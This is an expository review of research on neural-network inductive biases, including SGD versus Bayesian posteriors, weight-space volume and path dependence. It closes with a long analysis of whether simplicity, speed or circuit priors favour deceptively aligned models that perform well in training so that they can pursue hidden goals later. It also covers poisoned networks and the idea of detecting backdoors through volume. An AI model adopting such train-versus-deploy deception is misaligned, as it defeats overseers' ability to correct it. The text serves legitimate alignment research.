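P_B(f | S) is the posterior probability of the function f given the training set S, and P_SGD(f | S) is the probability that SGD, starting from random weights, ends at f. The two differ for the threshold unit, which output 1 on (1,1) with probability 5/8 after training, compared with 3/4 under the posterior.

### One optimiser that samples the posterior and one that doesn't

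Without its threshold, the two-weight unit outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose both weights start as random draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the only training example is (1,2)→5. The weight pairs with zero loss form the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so w₂ moves twice as far as w₁ and the path meets the line at a right angle. The final position along the line therefore depends only on the random start, and in this example gradient descent samples exactly from the posterior. On the new input (1,0), the trained unit's output averages 1 and is negative in about 13% of runs.

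Adam, a popular variant of SGD, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradient. This cancels the factor of two, so both weights change by the same amount and the path meets the line at a different angle. The output on (1,0) averages 1.67 and is negative in about 4% of runs, although the class, prior, data and final loss are unchanged.

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that such effects deserve more attention in neural networks. They think researchers judge optimisers too much by how fast they converge and should also design them to produce solutions with chosen properties, as they already do with architectures. The optimiser's influence complicates a developer's attempt to steer training through the prior, because a prior that works with one optimiser may work differently with another.

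### Counting the functions that training finds

Mingard and colleagues measured both sides of the hypothesis for networks of moderate size. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 images from the MNIST collection. They defined a function by the labels it gives to 100 test images. About 1.3 × 10³⁰ such functions are compatible with perfect training accuracy. To estimate P_SGD, they trained the network a million times from different random weights, stopped each run after the first pass through the data with no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared.

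They could not estimate P_B by drawing random weights, because almost none would fit 10,000 labels, so they used a Gaussian process instead. The output of a very wide random network is a sum of many small contributions, so its outputs on any set of images follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The architecture determines how strongly the outputs on two images correlate. For example, if the output on a test image has a correlation of 0.9 with the output on a single training image whose target is +1, and both outputs have variance 1, then the test output has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.19 once the training image is fitted. It is therefore positive with a probability of about 98%. With a correlation of 0.2, that probability is only 58%. The same calculation with all 10,000 training images gives a posterior that they could sample from directly. The calculation is exact only for infinitely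 wide networks.

The two distributions were very similar. SGD misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, and the Gaussian process 1.61%. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both distributions. Their probabilities under the two usually agreed to within a factor of ten, while the average function compatible with the training data has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.70% of SGD's total probability and 99.96% of the posterior's.

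Similar correlations appeared with Adam and three other variants of SGD, and with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing. The correlation was weaker for an LSTM classifying film reviews. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, made the best function found more probable under both the posterior and Adam. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main source of inductive bias and that the optimiser has second-order effects.

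The agreement is less remarkable than it might seem from the number of functions. The researchers also found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so the probability of a whole labelling is close to the product of 100 probabilities, one per image. Much of the result therefore amounts to SGD and the posterior having similar error rates on each image. This still supports the hypothesis, but the evidence is closer to 100 comparisons than to a thousand.

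The test also cannot detect some differences that matter for safety, because it compares networks only on 100 images from the same source as the training data. Two networks that label those images alike count as one function even if they behave differently everywhere else. Functions with many errors were too rare to appear in any sample, so the researchers used a further approximation and found that posterior probability falls roughly exponentially with the number of errors. They could only conjecture that SGD's probabilities fall the same way.

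### Training by guessing

A more direct approach is to sample from the posterior without approximation. Chiang, Ni and colleagues did this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) using guess-and-check, which draws all the weights at random and repeats until the network gets every training label right. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that do not. If so, almost any method that fits the training data should generalise.

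The volume hypothesis is about which functions dominate the posterior, and Mingard and colleagues' hypothesis is about whether SGD follows that posterior. Equal average accuracy for SGD and guessing would support both hypotheses but would not prove that the two methods find the same functions.

If every labelling were equally likely, guess-and-check would need about 65,000 draws to fit 16 two-class examples and over four billion to fit 32. Chiang and colleagues therefore used between 2 and 32 training images from two classes, and LeNet, an early convolutional design, with just over 10,000 parameters. Some settings of its weights fit all the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images. Guess-and-check nevertheless had about the same test accuracy as SGD when the researchers compared networks with similar training losses, after rescaling the weights to make the losses comparable.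 They acknowledge that SGD would have done much better without that matching.

Larger tests in *Loss Landscapes are all you need* (2023) used ten classes and 100 to 1,000 examples. They replaced guessing with searches that make small random changes and keep the improvements. One of them, Pattern Search, changes a single weight at a time. Networks found by these searches also generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, but the researchers say that this doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis. A local search moves downhill from its starting point, so there is no reason to expect it to find solutions in proportion to their volume. The result does show that generalisation does not require gradients.

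Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison with SGD. Chiang and colleagues drew every initial weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes a network's outputs very large. Once such a network classifies an example correctly, the loss on that example is almost zero. For instance, if the correct output exceeds the wrong one by 10, the gradient is less than 1/20,000 of its largest possible value. SGD then nearly stops, leaving the boundary between the classes close to the training images.

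Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initial weights, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess-and-check 82.8%. With standard initial weights, scaled to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check did not improve, because rescaling the layers of this kind of ReLU network never changes its classifications. When they started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, which already fitted the data, further training improved almost all of them. In this setting, the functions that SGD tends to find take up only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

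This seems to contradict Mingard and colleagues, but the two studies use different posteriors. Guess-and-check accepts any network whose outputs fall on the right side of zero, however narrowly. The Gaussian process in Mingard and colleagues' main MNIST experiment treats the labels as targets of +1 and −1, so it favours networks that fit the data with some margin, as SGD does when it keeps lowering the loss. Their 10,000 examples also rule out far more bad functions than 16 examples do. But the difference in margins cannot be the whole explanation. After a single pass through the data, SGD's networks had margins similar to those of guessed networks, and Peleg and Hein found that they still generalised better than guessed networks with the same margin.

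### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the network to separate the architecture's bias from the optimiser's. They attribute the effect of a change in size to the architecture if it affects SGD and guess-and-check alike, and to the optimiser if it affects only SGD.

Widening the networks improved SGD but left guess-and-check almost unchanged. The probability that a random network fits the training data also stayed the same. Adding layers made guess-and-check less accurate, and SGD either got worse too or stayed level. The researchers therefore attribute the benefit of width to a bias of SGD and the harm from depth to a bias of the architecture, at least with so few examples. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well when data are plentiful.

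Chiang and colleagues reported that guess-and-check improves with width. According to Peleg and Hein, that trend depended on how Chiang's group normalised the loss. Dividing the outputs by the overall size of the weights is a fair way to compare networks of the same width, but not of different widths. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how fast the output changes with the input, the trend reversed.

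Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, avoided such complications by proving theorems about a simpler model. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. The table has low rank, meaning all its rows are combinations of a few patterns. The model represents the table as a product of weight matrices, sometimes with an activation function between them. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent generalises well on this task in many cases.

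As the matrices get wider, guess-and-check gets worse until it is no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. In a random product of two very wide matrices, each entry of the table is a sum of many small independent terms, and different entries become almost independent, so measuring some of them gives almost no information about the rest. The theorem covers activations that are symmetric around zero, such as tanh, but not ReLU.

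Depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues prove that with no activation function and suitably normalised Gaussian weights, guess-and-check approaches perfect generalisation as layers are added. A single pattern usually dominates a long product of random matrices, so the prior concentrates on tables of very low rank, which helps because the true table also has low rank. The two theorems rule out a general answer about "the architecture", because width and depth can change the posterior in opposite directions while gradient descent does well throughout.

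For ReLU networks, Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a more favourable result. They consider weights drawn uniformly from all those within fixed bounds that fit the n training examples. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can compute the true function, and the network in use has width W and depth D. Apart from logarithmic factors and the sizes of the input and output, the probability of a wrong answer on a new input is at most about

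w × d × W × D / n

The argument resembles the earlier count of how many settings of a wide network copy a narrow one. That count relied on weights with a limited set of values, because an exact copy has probability zero when weights are continuous. Madhow and Wang instead let every copied weight vary slightly, and calculate how much these weights can vary before the small network's outputs change too much.

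If w = 5, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 2, the product is 20,000, while the large network has about a million parameters. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the width, while the number of parameters grows with the square of the width. But for a fixed number of examples, the guarantee disappears as the network gets wider, so the theorem does not conflict with the failure that Alexander and colleagues found.

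The result also holds when an adversary has corrupted some training labels and the network must fit those labels too. If a fraction ε of the labels is corrupted, the error is at most about Wε for suitably large data sets. With 1,000 units per layer, this bound reaches 100% when one label in a thousand is wrong. The theorem covers only random sampling. It shows that a large network can generalise without a sophisticated optimiser, but it does not show that SGD returns the same functions as random sampling.

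### Estimating volume in trained networks

Finding the weights of a working language model by random sampling is infeasible, so Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from a trained network and estimate how much of the prior's probability lies in the region around it. They distinguish two main versions of the volume hypothesis.

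In the strong version, training draws weights from the Bayesian posterior, so the probability density at any setting θ depends only on the prior density ρ(θ) and the loss L(θ):

density at θ ∝ ρ(θ) × exp(−L(θ))

In the basin version, the probability that training ends in a given low-loss region is proportional to the prior probability of the neighbourhood around it, but the distribution inside the region can differ from the prior.

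Scherlis and Belrose think the strong version is probably false for real networks, for two reasons. One is that stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each step of gradient descent, samples from the posterior in principle but would need an unrealistically long time to visit all the regions in the right proportions.

The other reason applies within a single region. Suppose a bowl-shaped loss L is four times as steeply curved in one direction as in another, and the initial weights are spread equally in both. Gradient descent shrinks the spread by a factor of e^(−t) in the shallow direction and e^(−4t) in the steep one, where t is training time. At t = 2, the distribution of weights is about 400 times as wide in the shallow direction as in the steep one, whereas exp(−L) is only twice as wide. Adding noise of equal strength in all directions would restore the shape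 of exp(−L), but the noise in SGD is stronger in steep directions.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that the result can depend on whether the noise goes to zero before or after training time goes to infinity. With a little noise and unlimited time, a learner can cross between valleys in the loss and end up sampling from the posterior, but with no noise it stays in the valley where it started, however long it trains. A posterior with almost no noise may therefore describe noiseless training badly.

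Scherlis and Belrose measure what they call the local volume around a trained network. They move the network's weights in a random direction until its predictions differ from the original ones by more than a set amount, usually 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They repeat this in many directions and average the Nth powers of the distances, where N is the number of weights. The volume is proportional to this average. They also weight the result by the Gaussian distribution of initial weights, because some directions never affect the predictions and would otherwise make the volume infinite.

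Because each distance is raised to the power N, a direction in which a network with only 1,000 weights can move 1% further contributes about 21,000 times as much to the average. A few long directions therefore hold nearly all the volume, and random sampling usually misses them, so the simple estimate is typically too small by millions of orders of magnitude. The researchers improved it by sampling flatter directions more often, using gradient statistics that Adam already stores. The improved estimates are much larger and unlikely to greatly exceed the true value, but nobody knows how far below it they are.

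For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimated chance of drawing a network this similar from the initial distribution is about 1 in 10^(3.6×10⁸). That corresponds to 1.2 billion bits, or almost 39 per parameter, which is more than the 32 bits commonly used to store one. Either the probability estimate is still far too low, or the distribution of initial weights is an inefficient code for trained ones, or both.

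The volume hypothesis depends on how the volumes of networks that predict text well compare with one another. A tiny probability of finding this network before seeing any data does not count against the hypothesis, because every network that predicts text well may be similarly improbable.

Scherlis and Belrose made one such comparison with an image classifier of 3.4 million parameters. They "poisoned" a second copy by adding a loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still had a low loss on its ordinary training images, but it generalised worse and ended with a smaller local volume than the normal one. The difference appeared even when they measured volume on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved indistinguishably. The researchers hope such measurements could eventually help detect backdoors, scheming or other hidden behaviour.

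That use would need a good reference for comparison. For much of training, the poisoned network had a larger volume than the normal one. Its volume became the smaller of the two only after about 30,000 steps, once the poisoned network had begun to overfit. Volume also shrinks as any network learns more, so a small volume alone could reflect either knowledge or a hidden flaw. Because the researchers obtained the poisoned network by changing the objective, the experiment shows that it occupies less volume, but not that SGD would have avoided it for that reason. As a more direct test, they suggest estimating the prior probability of all the starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour.

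They also use volume to explain why Adam often generalises worse than SGD. Adam partly adjusts its steps for how strongly each weight affects the outputs. They argue that this partly undoes the uneven map from weights to functions that gives simple functions their advantage. Mingard and colleagues found only slight differences between optimisers on handwritten digits, so the effect may be small on easy tasks.

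### High and low path dependence

In the forum post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), Hebbar and Hubinger contrast high and low path dependence. With high path dependence, the result depends strongly on which circuits, or working parts of the network, form early. Those circuits differ between runs and last until training ends. With low path dependence, similar runs give similar results, and later circuits often replace earlier ones, so the order of learning hardly matters.

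High path dependence would make it hard to give training a pure theoretical prior, such as one that penalises only the number of gates in a circuit. Suppose two circuits solve a task. One has ten gates but is useless until all ten are in place. The other has twelve, and each new gate lowers the loss a little. Gradient descent builds the second circuit step by step. Once it works, the loss is close to zero, and so is the gradient that might have helped to build the smaller one. A penalty on gates would help only if it created a downhill path from the larger circuit to the smaller. The circuit that training produces then depends on both size and what Hebbar and Hubinger call findability, and no simple rule applied to the finished circuits can predict which one it will be.

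High path dependence also has advantages for safety. If a model's properties persist, developers can check for honesty or a dangerous goal halfway through training, when the model is easier to understand, and expect the result to remain valid. They can also intervene early. With low path dependence, a late reorganisation could remove the properties they had confirmed. However, low path dependence would make a second laboratory that copied the method with small differences more likely to get a similarly aligned model.

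Differences between random seeds, like those among Li and colleagues' parentheses models, are the most common evidence for high path dependence. Hebbar and Hubinger count such variation as path dependence, but it does not refute the Bayesian hypothesis, because a perfect posterior sampler also returns different functions on different runs. Mingard and colleagues' million networks also learned different functions, at frequencies close to the posterior's. Evidence against the hypothesis has to show that the frequencies differ from the posterior's, as in the threshold unit and in Peleg and Hein's comparison.

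Other evidence points towards low path dependence. In the discussion of the post, one commenter cites induction heads, components that continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it before. They form suddenly and at around the same stage in language models of many sizes, although the commenter notes that the timing seems to depend on how the model represents word positions. Fehlauer and colleagues' larger language models, which moved back towards agreement late in training, are also consistent with low path dependence. Another commenter doubts that one answer holds for all of machine learning, since results in reinforcement learning (training by reward) often vary greatly with the seed. Developers could then treat path dependence as a design choice in training. Hebbar and Hubinger take no firm position on whether high or low path dependence is typical.

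### How far the prediction reaches

On small classification tasks with plenty of data, the class and the prior predict which functions training commonly finds and roughly how often it finds them. They can also predict the direction in which some architecture changes will move the result. They do not account for the benefit of width that Peleg and Hein observed, and with very few examples their predictions of average accuracy can be wrong by more than ten percentage points.

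A factor of ten is close agreement when probabilities range over 30 orders of magnitude, but it is a large error in a safety estimate. If a misaligned function has a posterior probability of 1% and agreement is only within a factor of ten, training could produce that function in anywhere from one run in a thousand to one in ten.

The direct comparisons are also limited to scales far below that of modern language models. Mingard and colleagues used networks with only a few layers and binary classification, and exact sampling has not gone beyond a few dozen examples. Scherlis and Belrose measured the volume around a language model with 31 million parameters, but did not compare it with how often training produces such a model. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, still present volume as an alternative to the common explanation that SGD's own bias makes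 networks generalise.

Repeating the million-run experiment with a language model would be pointless even if someone could pay for it, because no two runs would give exactly the same function. Researchers would have to group models by some behaviour and compare each group's frequency with its posterior probability. They would need about 300 complete training runs to have a 95% chance of seeing, even once, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs. They would also need an estimate of that behaviour's posterior probability, which no current method provides for a large language model.

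## Whether preferring simple, fast or small models favours aligned ones

Nobody can yet estimate how probable a deceptive model is under a large network's prior, so researchers have asked more generally whether a simplicity, speed or circuit prior would make such a model more or less likely than an aligned one. The simplicity prior penalises program length, the speed prior running time, and the circuit prior the number of logic gates. Most of the arguments assume that path dependence is low enough for the prior to determine which model training produces.

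### The simplicity argument for deception

Hubinger (2022) argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that training will produce deceptive models by default. He assumes that training is so varied and demanding that a model can perform perfectly only if it fully understands what its developers want. He then compares three kinds of model that could perform perfectly.

| Model | Objective | Why it does well in training |
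|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | What the developers want, specified in full | It pursues that objective directly |
| Corrigibly aligned | Whatever a certain source, such as a person's instructions, indicates that the developers want | It consults the source and acts accordingly |
| Deceptive | Any long-term objective | Doing well keeps training from changing it, so it can pursue its objective later |

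A corrigible model has a pointer to what the developers want, while an internally aligned model has a built-in description of it. A duckling also relies on a pointer. It has no built-in description of its mother and follows the first thing it sees. This rule is short to specify but goes wrong when the first thing is a person. A corrigible model's pointer must identify the right source in every situation that training covers.

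Hubinger divides the length of each model's description into three parts:

total length = world model + search procedure + objective

All three models need the same world model, because they all have to represent their environment, and nearly the same search procedure for finding good actions. Only their objectives differ. An internally aligned model's objective has to specify everything the developers want, while a corrigible model's has to specify a pointer to what they want. A deceptive model can have whichever long-term objective is shortest to describe. It still needs information about what the developers want, but it can infer this from its world model each time it runs, which takes computation but doesn't make its description longer.

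Suppose the developers' objective takes 300 bits to specify, the pointer takes 100 and the shortest long-term objective takes 20. Under a prior proportional to 2^(−length), the deceptive model is 2⁸⁰ times as probable as the corrigible one. If the developers wanted something more complicated, their objective and the pointer would take more bits, but the shortest long-term objective would still take 20.

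These numbers are invented, and Hubinger doesn't know the real ones. If alignment is 10 bits "underwater", as he puts it, the odds against an aligned model are about 1,000 to 1, which he thinks developers might overcome with something as modest as combining several models. A gap of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training. He also expects the argument to be weaker when the training objective is very simple, such as predicting text.

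Hubinger reaches the same conclusion for high path dependence by comparing possible training paths. Early in training, a model has rough proxies for what the developers want, such as "go right" in a game where the coin is always on the right. To become internally aligned, it would need perfect proxies before it learned much about the training process. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely, because each improvement to a proxy brings less benefit than the last, so training would also improve the world model. A corrigible model needs a long series of corrections to its pointer, whereas a deceptive model needs only one change, which turns an existing proxy into a long-term objective. If the model already understands training and can plan, it will then perform as well as its understanding allows. After that, there is little training pressure to change the objective, because any long-term objective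 would produce the same good behaviour.

That comparison depends on the claim that extending a proxy into the long term takes only a small change to the weights, which Hubinger asserts but does not demonstrate. He says the three routes are not exhaustive and real models will probably be a mixture.

### What "simple" means and how much it saves

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith argues that these debates often leave the word "simple" too vague. Hubinger measures simplicity by how long a network's algorithm would be if rewritten in a language such as Python, so the result depends partly on the choice of language. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters the network uses for the algorithm. This measure has a clearer link to training, because an algorithm that needs fewer parameters leaves more free to improve performance elsewhere. He warns against using "simpler" to mean only "more probable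 under the prior", since simplicity then cannot explain why a model is probable.

Recent experiments support the premise that training favours some kind of simplicity, though not necessarily the kind Hubinger or Carlsmith means. In 2026, for example, Marty and colleagues used the speed at which networks learned each rule to predict when the networks would switch rules.

Carlsmith then estimates how much capacity a deceptive model could save. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters on average. Leaving one concept out of the objective would therefore save at most about a millionth of the model's capacity.

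Even that is too generous, because a deceptive model needs the concept of honesty in its world model anyway. The comparison should count only the extra parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into an objective. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but once a model has both concepts, it is not obvious that pursuing wabi-sabi takes more parameters than pursuing pleasure. If the world model contains 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, pointing to an aligned objective of average complexity would take at most 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest deceptive one, which is one part in 20 billion of a trillion-parameter model.

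A difference that takes up a tiny share of a model's capacity can still have a large effect on selection. Under a prior proportional to 2^(−length), a 50-bit difference makes the shorter objective about 10¹⁵ times as probable, however large the rest of the model is. The penalty can be even greater under singular learning theory. If 50 extra parameters each affected the loss quadratically, they would add 25 to λ, which with a million examples would multiply the odds against the longer model by 10¹⁵⁰. But if simplicity helps only by freeing parameters for other work, which is the explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing, then saving 50 parameters out of a trillion would hardly matter. Hubinger's argument depends on something close to the assumption that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity, which Carlsmith does not assume.

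The deceptive model might not be the simpler one. Carlsmith points out that reasoning about when to behave well and when to defect could require its own parameters, so the search procedure might not be the same in all three models. In the 50-bit example, an extra 51 bits for this reasoning would reverse the advantage.

A strong simplicity prior also implies that if "maximise hydrogen" were the shortest long-term objective, training on a game about gold coins should produce a model that pursues hydrogen. This would be a strange result, and Carlsmith is sceptical of it. Defenders of the argument could reply that concepts used often in training become easier to turn into objectives, but that would also favour the developers' own objective. And if training keeps simplifying a deceptive model's objective, the model has less reason to behave well in training, because doing so will not preserve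 that objective.

Experiments support a general simplicity bias, but nobody has measured the complexity of an aligned objective and a deceptive one in the same network. The claim that the deceptive objective is simpler therefore rests only on argument.

### Counting arguments and overfitting

Hubinger also argues by counting. He says there is essentially one way to have exactly the developers' objective, several ways to point to it, and a vast number of long-term objectives that would motivate deception. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of the argument, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely.

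Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network learning to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function chosen uniformly from all those that fit the training set would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each remaining problem right, so it would solve about 5,000 of the other 99,999,008. Trained networks solve far more. Counting functions this way also implies that larger networks, which can express more bad functions, should generalise worse, but wider networks usually generalise better.

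Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no known reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For the two-weight threshold unit, OR has a probability of 1/6 if the unit's six functions are equally likely, but 1/4 if all directions in the plane of weights are equally likely.

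In the discussion that followed, Hubinger replied that the overfitting argument relies on a count of functions, when the right count is of the programs or parameter settings that compute them. Suppose a model has eight million bits of memory, and a lookup table for the training set takes up four million. The remaining four million bits can take any values, whether they store answers to other inputs or do nothing, so there are 2^4,000,000 such models. A general rule that takes only 10,000 bits leaves 7,990,000 bits free, so 2^7,990,000 models contain it, which is 2^3,990,000 times as many. For the same reason, wide networks favour functions that narrow ones can compute.

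A proper count is therefore a simplicity argument in another form, since a shorter specification leaves more bits free. It predicts generalisation, so the success of neural networks does not refute it. But Hubinger's reply also means that the count has to weight each possible goal by the share of parameter settings that produce it, rather than just list the goals.

Belrose answered that nobody had done this for neural networks. Training adjusts the parameters of a network with a fixed structure rather than searching over programs or circuits of different lengths, and the Gaussian-process approximation already gives a prior for very wide networks. Hubinger agreed that a count based on such a prior would be the right kind, but said it is hard to connect a prior over weights to a property like deception. He also said he had no airtight mathematical proof that deception was likely. The overfitting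 objection does not refute his form of reasoning, but the quantity it depends on is still unknown.

Belrose and Pope also question whether a network has a separate objective to count. They think a network learns many habits of behaviour, which people may or may not find useful to summarise as a goal. A general search procedure that works with any objective usually takes more of a network's resources than methods specialised for a particular task.

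A system with an explicit internal objective may still not pursue that objective in the world. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that generates many surgical plans and selects the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough candidates, they expect it to find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than a plot to blackmail the hospital's managers. The example is a good reason not to infer scheming from an internal score alone. It is less reassuring about a model that plans well and has an accurate world model, which is the case Hubinger assumes.

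They add that the known biases of neural networks are evidence against deception. Networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a deceptive model must change its behaviour dramatically when it detects an opportunity. Kövér and colleagues' 2026 theorem supports this general bias, but their transformers also learned to copy a single bit, so training can produce a network whose output depends on one cue. Deployment may also differ from training in many ways at once.

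A commenter on the essay cites an experiment in which agents played a video game where the coin was always at the right edge, and learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in about 2% of training episodes fixed the problem, even though astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted those episodes. Another commenter replied that an agent capable of deception would collect the coin in training whatever its objective was, and that these agents were far from capable of deception. The experiment is therefore evidence against predicting what training will produce by naively counting possible rules, but it does not test Hubinger's argument about deceptive models.

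Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, while Hubinger considers it the default outcome. Neither estimate comes from a calculation with a network's actual prior.

### Why a time penalty looked promising

A deceptive model has to do more work than an aligned one. To choose an action in training, it has to:

1. work out what training rewards;
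2. infer that doing well now will help it pursue its own objective later;
3. check whether it is still in training or has a safe opportunity to defect;
4. solve the task.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a strong simplicity prior could select deceptive models, but he conjectured that the fastest way to solve a problem would not involve deception. An internally aligned model only has to solve the task. If a deceptive model first reasons at length about whether to answer correctly, and always concludes "yes" in training, a faster model could skip that reasoning and start from "yes".

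How much protection this offers depends on how heavily running time is penalised relative to description length. Suppose an aligned model takes a million steps, and a deceptive one takes 200 more but has a description 50 bits shorter. If each step adds as much to the penalty as one bit of description, the aligned model's total penalty is lower by 150 bits. If instead each doubling of the running time adds one bit, the 200 extra steps add only about 0.0003 bits, and the deceptive model's total is lower by almost 50. A developer would have to set the relative penalty correctly without knowing how long either model's description is.

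Memory can reduce the extra computation the deceptive model needs. Instead of repeating the whole argument for every input, the model can work out once that it should do what training rewards, store that conclusion, and look it up afterwards.

A strong time penalty may also make models less useful. For example, a model might learn to simulate balls bouncing in a box from examples in which each ball collides only with its neighbours. The fastest program would check only neighbouring pairs and fail once the balls mixed. A shorter program would apply one rule to every pair and keep working. An extreme time penalty can favour a table that stores the training answers and is useless for other inputs.

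Hubinger also argues from double descent that a speed prior would produce models that generalise badly, which would give developers a reason to abandon it. If parameter count is a proxy for computation, the fastest model that fits the training data is the smallest one that reaches zero training error, and this is where test error peaks. But the experiments he relies on vary a network's width, which changes the amount of parallel work rather than the number of consecutive steps, so they provide little evidence about a penalty on depth. Language models also perform about equally well over a wide range of width-to-depth ratios, which suggests that developers could penalise depth without losing much performance.

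Another option is to penalise the average time over inputs instead of the maximum. A language model that reasons in text before answering could then have an incentive to keep its reasoning short on easy questions, where deception would be an unnecessary step. On hard questions it would already be reasoning at length, and Hubinger thinks deception might still be the easiest way to reach a good answer. He expects such a penalty to produce a model that is deceptive on only some inputs, and he does not claim that it would generalise well.

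Deception plausibly takes extra computation, but no experiment has measured how much in a trained model. Within a single forward pass, the extra computation may not affect training at all. A standard network performs the same operations whatever function it computes, so removing a step used for deception does not make it faster.

### Small circuits

Circuit size penalises both long descriptions and long computations. A large lookup table needs many gates, and so does a short program with a long running time, because a circuit without loops needs separate gates for every step.

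Wyeth and Sturtivant (2023), in *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory*, make a preference for simplicity precise for Boolean functions. They build circuits from NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1, and define a function's complexity as the number of gates in the smallest circuit that computes it. In one natural version of their prior, circuit size g has probability 2^(−(g+1)), and circuits of the same size are equally likely. A function's prior probability is the total probability of the circuits that compute it.

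Measuring circuit size avoids some of the problems with program length. Changing the basic gate requires only a simple conversion, so the measure depends less on an arbitrary choice of language. Every circuit also finishes in time proportional to its size, whereas a short program may run for a very long time or never stop. Finding the smallest circuit is still a difficult search problem.

Wyeth and Sturtivant also prove that predicting with the smallest circuit works well when the true function has a small circuit. The predictor sees a function's outputs one at a time and predicts the next one using the smallest circuit consistent with those seen so far. If every smallest circuit gives the wrong next output, the next smallest circuit must have at least one more gate. The predictor can therefore make at most 1,000 such errors on a function that needs 1,000 gates, even if the function has a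 million inputs. The bound does not cover errors made when several smallest circuits disagree and one of them is right.

The proof concerns accuracy, and a deceptive circuit can be just as accurate in training. The hope that small circuits are safe comes from a different argument. Suppose part of a circuit computes a bit that is 1 when the input comes from training and 0 otherwise. Replacing the bit with a constant 1 and deleting the gates that computed it leaves all the training outputs unchanged. The new circuit is smaller and no longer distinguishes training from deployment, so a smallest circuit cannot contain such a separate check.

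A deceptive circuit may not have such a removable part, because its check could be so entangled with useful computation that no efficient method could separate them. That alone would not refute Christiano's conjecture, which requires only that a smaller circuit exists, even if no one can find it. The conjecture is harder to defend for a circuit that starts without a deceptive policy but finds one while it runs.

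### Hubinger's reduction

Hubinger used this possibility to argue that even the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive. In his argument, a task T specifies the possible states and actions, the probability of starting in each state, how actions change the state, and the rewards. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and V_T(π) is its expected total reward on T. A test C labels a policy deceptive if the policy behaves deceptively in at least one state.

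1. Take a set of m tasks, such as "classify this image using these training examples". Let π_learn be the smallest circuit whose average reward over the set is at least B. Assume that π_learn works by searching for a good policy for each task and then running it.
2. Assume that on one of the tasks, T_bad, this search returns a deceptive policy.
3. Build a combined task T\*. It starts by choosing one of the m tasks at random, with equal probability, and then follows that task's rules and rewards. Its states are all the states of the original tasks, each labelled with the task it comes from.
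4. The expected reward of any policy on T\* is then the average of its rewards on the original tasks: V_T\*(π) = (1/m) × the sum of V_T(π) over the m tasks.
5. A circuit therefore reaches B on T\* exactly when its average over the original tasks is at least B. The smallest circuit that does so is again π_learn.
6. The states of T\* include those of T_bad, where π_learn behaves deceptively. The smallest circuit for the single task T\* is therefore deceptive.

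The construction works, apart from possible ties between circuits of the same size. As one commenter observed, the proof doesn't depend on what C means, so it would work for any other property of a policy. The reasons to expect deception all come from the assumptions in steps 1 and 2. The tasks must also be natural, because the result would be trivial for a task that requires deception, such as imitating a con artist.

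The assumption in step 2 is plausible because the fastest search may not find the fastest policy. Suppose a search tries programs in order of length and stops at the first one that works. A deceptive program is 10 bits long and runs for 200 steps, while an aligned one is 20 bits long and runs for 100. The search reaches the deceptive program after at most about 2,000 attempts but would need about a million to reach the aligned one. A penalty on the total cost of searching and running would favour stopping at the deceptive program, even though the aligned one runs twice as fast. The outer preference for small circuits has then produced an inner preference for short programs, and Hubinger's simplicity argument applies to the inner search.

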